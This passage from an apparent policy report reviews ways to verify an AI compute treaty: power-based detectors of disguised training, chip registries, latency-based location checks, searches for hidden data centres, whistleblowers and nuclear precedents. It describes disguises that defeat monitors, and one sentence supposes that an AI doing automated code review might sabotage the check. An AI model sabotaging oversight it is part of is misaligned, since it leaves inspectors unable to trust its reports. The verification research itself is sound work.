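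Large clusters have a slower rhythm because thousands of chips work in step and must exchange gradients before any can start the next cycle. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as a high-power phase that fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, followed by a low-power phase. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a cycle, whereas *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike during the exchange. Either way, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls roughly once a second. If a run spans several sites, the same rhythm appears at each, which could help with multi-site runs that the proposed zero-knowledge proofs don't yet cover.

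Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software regroups them at every step. This spreads the changes in power over many frequencies.

### Detectors for single chips and servers

The largest set of recordings comes from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June. Once a second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia chips. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

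In September, Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the Verifier could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 930 ordinary traces, covering 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways.

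Both teams sorted their recordings with a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly sorted 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it hadn't learned from. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. On chip models absent from its examples, it was at least 99% accurate when the work was undisguised. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate on language models absent from its examples. Accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second, so a Verifier could use much cheaper equipment.

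Disguised training was harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari attacked their own classifier over five rounds with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected none of the training in one family. When trained on other disguises, it detected an average of 95.2% of training in a family absent from its training data. That average was 92.2% when it included disguises built with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training hidden by those disguises, and all of it after examples of them were added to its training data.

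Gargiulo and Kulp's results follow the same pattern. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the 17 language models:

| Training recorded | Classifier trained on ordinary traces only | Hardened with the other three disguises | Hardened with all four, tested on unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
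| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguise D, with an extra test | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The extra test looks for the dip during a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp devised it after seeing disguise D, so the last row is weak evidence of how well the test would work on a new disguise. In both studies, an unfamiliar disguise was a bigger problem for the classifier than an unfamiliar model or chip. The Verifier therefore has to keep its classifier secret and keep trying to defeat it, since a Prover with a copy could test disguises against it indefinitely in its own laboratory.

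Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, because traffic between chips leaves further traces. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training under every disguise they tried. This is encouraging, since a large run needs many chips, but their experiments used no more than eight, all in one server.

The two sensors also differ in who controls them. The built-in counters pass through software on the Prover's machine, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against an operator only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. A cloud company monitoring its customers doesn't have this problem, because the customers don't control the underlying machine. The study therefore supports Heim and colleagues' expectation that cloud providers could learn to distinguish training from other work. A probe doesn't depend on the Prover's software,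 but inspectors need access to the hardware to install it and probably have to stay on site to guard it.

### Flagging whatever the Prover hasn't declared

A classifier can also fail on innocent work that its examples didn't include. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of inference covered only reading prompts, not generating answers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The hardened classifier caught all three runs of a type of disguised training that was absent from both classifiers' examples, but it also flagged every window of prompt-reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt-reading but completely missed the best-hidden run. A Verifier couldn't have predicted either result from the classifiers' examples.

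Kimpson's November study tests an alternative that needs no examples of training. The Verifier first records the Prover's declared work, and a program then flags anything that doesn't resemble the recordings. Over 23.4 hours of measurements on one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

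The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The detector raised no false alarms during the half-hour of actual service, but a test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

The method also depends completely on the reference recordings. A monitor based on recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. If the recordings leave out a declared activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the Verifier at least knows that something is wrong. But with some flawed or corrupted recordings, the monitor fails without any warning. In one such case it missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording and regularly test the monitor by running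 training themselves. These tests have to resemble well-hidden training, because a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training.

A company that serves many models to millions of customers would have to declare and record far more than the work of one small model. Kimpson didn't test how the overhead of recording grows as a company declares more work.

### A meter on the building's power supply

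Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large project, but a building may need only a few power meters. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studied whether a building's meter could detect the rhythm of a large training run. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one using Ko and Zhu's model of training power and their own model of inference.

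A test for a steady beat doesn't work well, because the rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up, slow down or wait for one another. The paper borrows a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that follows a drifting signal:

1. Cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far the power at each frequency stands out from the typical level.
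3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies, subtracting a penalty for every jump.
4. Report training if the path's average score is higher than 99% of the scores from simulated inference.

Step 3 is what separates a drifting rhythm from noise. If Lⱼ is the logarithm of how far the chosen frequency stands out in frame j, and dⱼ is the size of the jump from the frame before it, in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz, the score for N frames is

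V = (ΣLⱼ − Σdⱼ) / N.

A real training run keeps Lⱼ high with small jumps in frequency between frames. Noise also has strong frequencies in every frame, but they change from one frame to the next, so the penalty for jumping between them cancels the gain in strength.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at every level of drift. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight kinds of disguise across 46 settings, and the method detected at least 95% of the training in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, which they developed separately, hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows.

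The meter only has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An operator's existing equipment may still be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads critical devices at most every three seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the recorders used on electricity grids take 30 or 60 readings a second, which is fast enough. But a utility usually owns these recorders, so a rival state would have to trust the utility or install its own recorders.

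### A year of false alarms

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a facility that never trained anything would set off about 1,050 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, because a year contains 105,120 five-minute windows.

Suppose instead that the facility trains a forbidden model on one day of the year. That is a realistic length, since ten thousand H100s reach the draft treaty's limit in 28 hours. At 96% detection, the 288 windows of that day produce about 276 true alarms, and the other 364 days produce about 1,048 false ones, so only about 21% of alarms are true. If the Prover uses the best disguise and the detector catches 27% of the windows, the forbidden day produces about 78 true alarms, and the share of alarms that are true falls to about 7%. Most alarms are false because windows of permitted work far outnumber windows of forbidden training, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

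The Verifier can still easily recognise the forbidden day by counting alarms over the whole day. An honest day has about three alarms, while the forbidden day has about 78. If false alarms are independent, fewer than one honest day in a thousand has ten or more.

Kimpson and colleagues pool the windows more efficiently. For each window, they calculate p, the share of honest windows with a score at least as high. They then multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by

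1 / (2√p).

A window that outscores 99% of honest ones (p = 0.01) multiplies the total by 5, and an average honest window (p = 0.5) multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row at p = 0.01. At an honest facility the multiplier averages 1, so the total has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing 1,000, however long the Verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test gave three false alarms, close to the intended rate.

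The pooled test caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The disguise worked much better for some runs than for others, and 15 of the 200 simulated runs set off alarms in no more than 2% of windows, hardly more than an honest facility would. Watching longer with this test therefore wouldn't have helped catch most of the runs that escaped. Even for the runs it caught, a day may be too long if the training takes only a day or two.

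Pooling also makes the number of false alarms manageable. If the Verifier restarts the test every day, an honest facility produces a false alarm about once in three years. A hundred such facilities would produce about 37 a year, compared with 105,000 from single windows. But if only one of those facilities trained a forbidden model on one day of the year, the Verifier would still get about 37 false alarms and at most one true one. Raising the alarm level to 100,000 would reduce false alarms a hundredfold but delay detection. Even then, an alarm would be enough reason to inspect a facility but not to accuse its owner.

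The same arithmetic applies to detectors on chips. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% per 30-second window held in normal use, a single chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day, and a cluster of ten thousand chips would produce nearly 900,000.

All of these calculations assume that false alarms are random, but many would have a lasting cause. Kimpson and colleagues tested loads that don't train a model but have a similar cycle, including a chip's own power-management loop, a non-AI program and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Their classifiers misclassified each of these as training at least 97% of the time. If a facility ran such a load, the apparent evidence of training would grow stronger every hour even though no training was taking place. The Verifier would need access to each site to learn about its harmless cycles in advance.

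### What hiding costs the operator

A Prover can usually hide training from a power sensor only by training less efficiently. Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguises on four language models and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

Kimpson and colleagues found disguises that didn't slow the chips down but made the model learn less from each operation. They measured this by training a language model with 30 million parameters on one A100, with and without the disguises. The two that hid the most from the building's meter required 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result. The one that required less computation was also more effective, and tuning the training settings reduced its extra computation from 93% to 81%.

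The extra computation makes other checks more likely to catch the Prover. Under Shavit's sampling scheme, a run that takes nearly twice as many chip-days is nearly twice as likely to include a chip that inspectors pick. The run also draws power for longer, so the meter records more data that could serve as evidence. On ten thousand H100s, a run at the draft treaty's limit would take about 54 hours instead of 28.

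Kimpson and colleagues consider this expensive, and it would be for a company spending $100 million on a model. A government that expects a lasting advantage over its rival might accept the expense anyway. Nobody knows whether the penalty measured on such a small model also applies to a frontier model, or whether there is a disguise with a smaller penalty.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

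The four studies cover very different parts of the problem:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters in the chip | Probe on the chip's power cables | Meter on the building's supply | Probe on the chip's power cables |
| Who controls it | The Prover, unless the hardware protects the readings | The Verifier | The Verifier | The Verifier |
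| Power data | Measured | Measured | Simulated | Measured |
| Largest system | 8 chips in one server | 1 chip | A simulated data centre | 1 chip |
| Result for the hardest disguise tested | 43% of training windows | 48–88% of traces, or 98–100% with the extra test | 87% of runs within a day | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Cost of hiding | No overall figure | 28–69% of training speed | 93–267% more computation, measured on a small model | Not measured |

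The percentages in the fifth row can't be compared with each other, because each study used its own disguises and counted something different. No study has tested a detector on measurements from a frontier-scale cluster. The studies with real measurements used at most eight chips, and the only study of a whole data centre relies on a simulation.

*When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) analyses grid measurements of a real 100-megawatt AI training load from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, and finds a main cycle slower than once a second. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that a year-long record from Dominion contained a workload cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds, which analysts had first mistaken for a stability problem on the grid. This supports the premise that large AI workloads produce a regular cycle in power measurements, but nobody was hiding anything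 at these sites, and neither analysis tests how reliably a meter could tell training from inference. The observed cycle is slower than the range Kimpson and colleagues assumed for large training runs, though their detector searches frequencies low enough to include it. It falls in the same range as the power-management loop they measured on an A100, so a Verifier that ignored cycles at the frequencies of known hardware rhythms could miss real training.

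The signal may weaken for reasons unrelated to cheating. Large power swings can damage the grid, and utilities have begun to limit them. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company, another American utility, caps the swings of large sites at 10 megawatts for cycles between 0.1 and 5 hertz. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by about 30% in each cycle, so a 100-megawatt site would swing by about 30 megawatts and would probably have to install batteries or other equipment to smooth its load. The Verifier could place its meter between that equipment and the chips. If the equipment is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too, which removes much of the advantage of measuring at the edge of the building.

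Even if they detected training perfectly, none of the four could tell the Verifier which model the chips are training, on what data, or how many FLOP the run has used. A site with permission to fine-tune small models would produce training signals every day, and a forbidden run could look much the same. A detector also can't confirm that a run keeps its weight updates. Kimpson found that runs that discarded every update set off the same alarm as real training.

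Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because most of its computation may be inference. A detector could correctly label that computation as inference without revealing that it was part of a training run. None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning.

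## Field evidence: finding undeclared chips and data centres

A power meter or a network tap can only watch chips whose location the Verifier knows. If the Prover keeps enough chips somewhere else, it can pass every check at its declared sites and carry out the forbidden run where no inspector goes. How many chips that takes depends on the limit. The times below assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

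| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A patient Prover needs to hide only a hundred chips to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, but would need roughly a hundred thousand to exceed a limit of 10²⁷. The Verifier can track chips from the factory and notice which ones disappear, or search for the buildings that house them.

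### Following chips from the factory

The directory of chips and owners in Shavit's sampling scheme is usually called a chip registry. The factory is the best place to start it because few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for such chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production. If every new chip goes into the registry, the Verifier only has to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

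Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach users directly from Nvidia, through server makers, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers worldwide. Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. The paper rates this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership structures.

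They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men staged an inspection to conceal that the equipment had already left. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the machines' labels and also test whether the machines work.

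The Verifier could also pick serial numbers from the registry at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to another country would probably not get back in time. The request would add little to the owner's normal work, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that their operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Rival states might find this harder to accept than an inspection, because the owner would have to wonder what the other side had done to the chip before returning it.

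### What a few milliseconds can prove

The Verifier can do some of this work remotely by checking a chip's location. It sets up a landmark server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

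Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the signal takes T milliseconds in one direction, the chip can be at most

D = 200 × T

kilometres from the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a Washington research institute, works through a case in which a Japanese company registers a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka:

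- If the chip really is in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds on average. The chip is then within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China.
- If the company has resold the chip and it is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, an area that includes all of Japan and most of China.

Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. The calculated distance is much larger because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

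A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that an owner can't easily make a distant chip seem nearby, because the owner can delay the signal but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. In the paper's tests, the method located one chip to within 79 kilometres and another, farther from the nearest server, to within 298 kilometres. With several servers, the Verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

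Because a state might have a connection faster than ordinary fibre, the Verifier could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. But the reply from Tokyo would then be consistent with a distance of up to 1,400 kilometres, which no longer rules out China. IAPS found in informal experiments that this stricter rule might fail to confirm more than half of the chips whose declared locations are true. More landmark servers near the border would help, although a rival could more easily attack servers close to it. In one study, an attacker who manipulated a third of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

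The cost is small compared with chipmakers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate it at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

None of this will locate a secret data centre. A chip in a shipping crate, or in a building without an internet connection, doesn't reply. The missing reply is suspicious only if the registry lists the chip, and even then the Verifier learns that the chip is missing but not where it went. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks backed by physical inspections would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention in the debate.

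A rival may also regard the check as a threat. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator met Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off-switch. Under a treaty, both sides would therefore probably want to examine the firmware and share control of the landmark servers.

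### Smuggled chips and chips without a known owner

According to CSET, chips are indisputably reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but the exact volume is unknown. Single smuggling cases can be very large. A June 2026 news story, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, values what appears to be the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 80,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in under four hours. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

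The owners of some legally sold chips are also unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

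They treat those million chips as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Most of the chips are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has tried to trace. Still, 100,000 of the chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four months if each were as fast as an H100. Public records alone therefore can't rule out a violation of even the highest limit in the table.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't tell you where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15% of them, even though it was looking for the largest sites. A state with access to company books and customs records could do much better, at least on its own territory.

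### New American rules on tracking and remote use

Congress is close to making tracking compulsory for exported chips. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would newly require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws in the negotiated text. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

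The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks on every exported chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose between signal delay, on-site audits and other methods (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can prepare.

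Industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for enforcement, as short of money and dependent on outdated technology.

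The committee's text covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad. It would help the United States track its own products, but wouldn't help China count the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's computing power is.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't establish who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The defence bill would also make the department require a licence for remote access.

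Enforcing such a rule requires checking cloud providers' customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity each customer receives, and they rate the method's effectiveness as medium. Under a treaty, these audits could catch a state that rents chips abroad under a company's name, which a search for hidden buildings would miss.

### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a large site needs unusual equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of hidden site. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres. Such a site normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with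 43% of larger ones.

A site with 1,000 chips draws about one megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container cooled by a few ordinary air-conditioning units.

The satellite estimate depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and the test was too small to establish the smallest size that anyone could detect.

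Electricity records show a different trace, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. At 10 megawatts, however, its load resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a large hospital campus. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, few enough to check one by one. They cite 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and at that level millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Their findings for sites that nobody is trying to conceal are roughly as follows:

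| Method | Smallest site it finds | Why it fails on smaller sites |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings |
| Aircraft and drones | 10,000 chips, sometimes 1,000 | Same reason; the state can also close its airspace |
| Electricity records | Clear at 100,000 chips, uncertain from 10,000 to 1,000 | A site with 100 chips uses as much power as many businesses |
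| Purchases, building permits and staff | No fixed size | Smaller projects leave fewer records and involve fewer people |
| Sensors for vibration, sound and radio emissions | No fixed size | Sensors must be close, so they can only confirm a suspicion |

Intercepted internet traffic helps little, because the heavy data exchange during training stays inside the building. Ground sensors are most useful for suspected underground sites, which cameras cannot photograph.

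Deliberate concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. For example, a site that generates its own power doesn't appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they wouldn't completely rule it out. They also admit that researchers have barely studied concealment. Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If imagery and power records each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a site, the Verifier would have a 75% chance of finding it.

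The success of this search therefore depends more on where the limit is set than on how good the satellites are. To break a limit of 10²⁷ within a few months, a Prover would need a site of about 100 megawatts, which has a good chance of attracting attention, whereas one container would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. The draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, which is about a six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

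### Training spread over many small sites

A Prover could also divide a large run among many small sites. A thousand containers with a hundred H100s each would hold 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in four months if dividing the run did not reduce efficiency. No single container would stand out in a satellite image or in electricity records.

Training across separate groups of chips is usually limited by the data they must exchange. Newer training methods that exchange far less would cut the traffic of each 128-chip group in the earlier bandwidth example to about 105 megabits a second, which a good office internet connection can carry. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that will make any given limit harder to enforce. They warn that such training could eventually move to consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out.

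But dividing the run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A registry would have 100,000 chips unaccounted for whether they were in one building or a thousand, so registries work better than satellites against this kind of evasion. A thousand sites also need a thousand power connections and many more deliveries and repairs, any of which could expose the project. The traffic between sites might also expose it, because that traffic has to cross public networks or private lines that someone else could notice.

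### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Every secret project needs people who know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI, a small enough group for an intelligence agency to watch for unusual moves. Agencies could also look for hiring, chip rentals and payments that don't fit a company's declared business.

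A rough calculation shows why the size of the staff matters. If each person on a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a staff of 200 produces at least one report with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With a staff of 20, the probability is only 18%. Real projects would probably keep secrets better than this, because a government can choose loyal people, tell most of them only part of the truth and threaten their families.

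Rewards and protection can make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Scher uses as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in an authoritarian state, an offer of asylum that includes their families may matter more than money.

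Inspectors could ask researchers whether they had taken part in forbidden work. An official from the researcher's own country would be present to prevent abuse, but could also discourage an honest answer. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted, because research usually leaves notes and experiment logs. Lie detectors are a weaker option because, although the CIA requires them for its staff, scientists have not established that they work for screening. A suspicious result could at most justify further investigation.

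Unlike a satellite search, human evidence can expose a site of any size, but nobody knows how often it will. A year without reports may mean that there is no secret project, or that the people involved are too frightened to report it. An informer may also have reasons to lie.

### Restrictions on research

The draft treaty would forbid some AI research as well as large training runs. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide. The research restrictions are meant to keep hidden sites from becoming harder to find every year.

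Restrictions on research are also harder to verify than restrictions on large training runs. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. That amount of compute is a thousandth of the draft treaty's limit on training, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors would also have no simple quantity to measure. If they found an experiment, they would have to decide whether it advances forbidden knowledge, and the researchers running it may not know that themselves until it is finished.

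Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the most advanced models eventually need more chips, which makes their work easier to detect. Scher also expects a criminal ban to reduce the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for monitored chips and three to stop dangerous knowledge or models from spreading. The ranking within each group is an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The mechanisms that Scher considers most useful overall are:

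- **For covert projects:** whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, both of which states already know how to use.
- **For declared organisations:** automated review of their code, and monitoring of what their AI models are asked to do. Only suspicious cases would go to a human inspector.
- **For training on monitored chips:** a check for new methods. A team that makes a discovery in secret would then have trouble using it on the large clusters where it would matter most.

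An inspector who relies on automated review has to confirm that the reviewing AI sees all the relevant code and that nobody has tricked it. Scher adds that the AI might try to sabotage the check. Governments could also misuse close monitoring of researchers to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. Whistleblower channels carry less of this risk because they don't require constant surveillance.

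Much of the evidence that comes from people could disappear as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, so informers and intelligence agencies have people to watch. A project that runs on copies of a capable AI model needs far fewer people, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. If governments let such models spread before restricting research, they will have to rely much more on finding the chips.

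## Arms control precedents and expert judgement

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hidden sites before. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, while Iraqi engineers worked secretly on a bomb. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and its member states then gave it new ways to look for undeclared work. Such precedents show what states have accepted and how they have cheated, and expert forecasts show what specialists expect from new methods. Neither shows that a monitoring device works when its owner tries to defeat it.

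### From nuclear material to chips

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect on site and what it learns elsewhere, for example from the press or other governments. To go undetected, a false report therefore has to agree with evidence that the state doesn't control.

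Declarations carry over most easily to AI, since developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. Krawec rates an expanded version of this voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, but gives a low rating to compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data centre, because no international body has the power to demand them. Krawec gives the highest rating to a public database, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. It would be modelled on an IAEA database that automatically collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day for analysts to check.

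These ratings mostly reflect how easy a tool would be to introduce, and are weak evidence of how many violations it would catch. A database of public information will miss whatever a state keeps secret. So far, public records don't identify the owners of millions of AI chips.

The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material, which work like a shop's stocktaking:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

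If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 20,000 and scraps 500, it should end with 119,500. If inspectors count only 119,000, the missing 500 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about 23 days. Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium because each chip has a serial number, while some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment.

A correct count of chips establishes less than a correct count of plutonium. Plutonium that is still in the store can't also be in a bomb, but a chip can be used in a forbidden training run and be back at its permitted work when the inspector arrives. The Verifier has to account for how each chip has been used over time, as well as where it is, and nuclear accounting offers no method for that.

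Seals and cameras are similarly limited because they don't reveal what chips compute. An intact seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has taken any out, but an intact seal on a server shows only that nobody has opened the case. The chips inside may have been training a forbidden model all month. Cameras can record people and equipment entering and leaving, but they would miss this training too.

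On-site inspections carry over better, and there is a precedent for keeping inspectors out of the most sensitive areas. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and let Soviet inspectors do the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could check large objects leaving the site without touring the production lines. A gateway on a data centre's outer cables follows the same principle, but catching smuggled model weights is harder because they fit on a few hard drives, whereas a missile needs a large vehicle.

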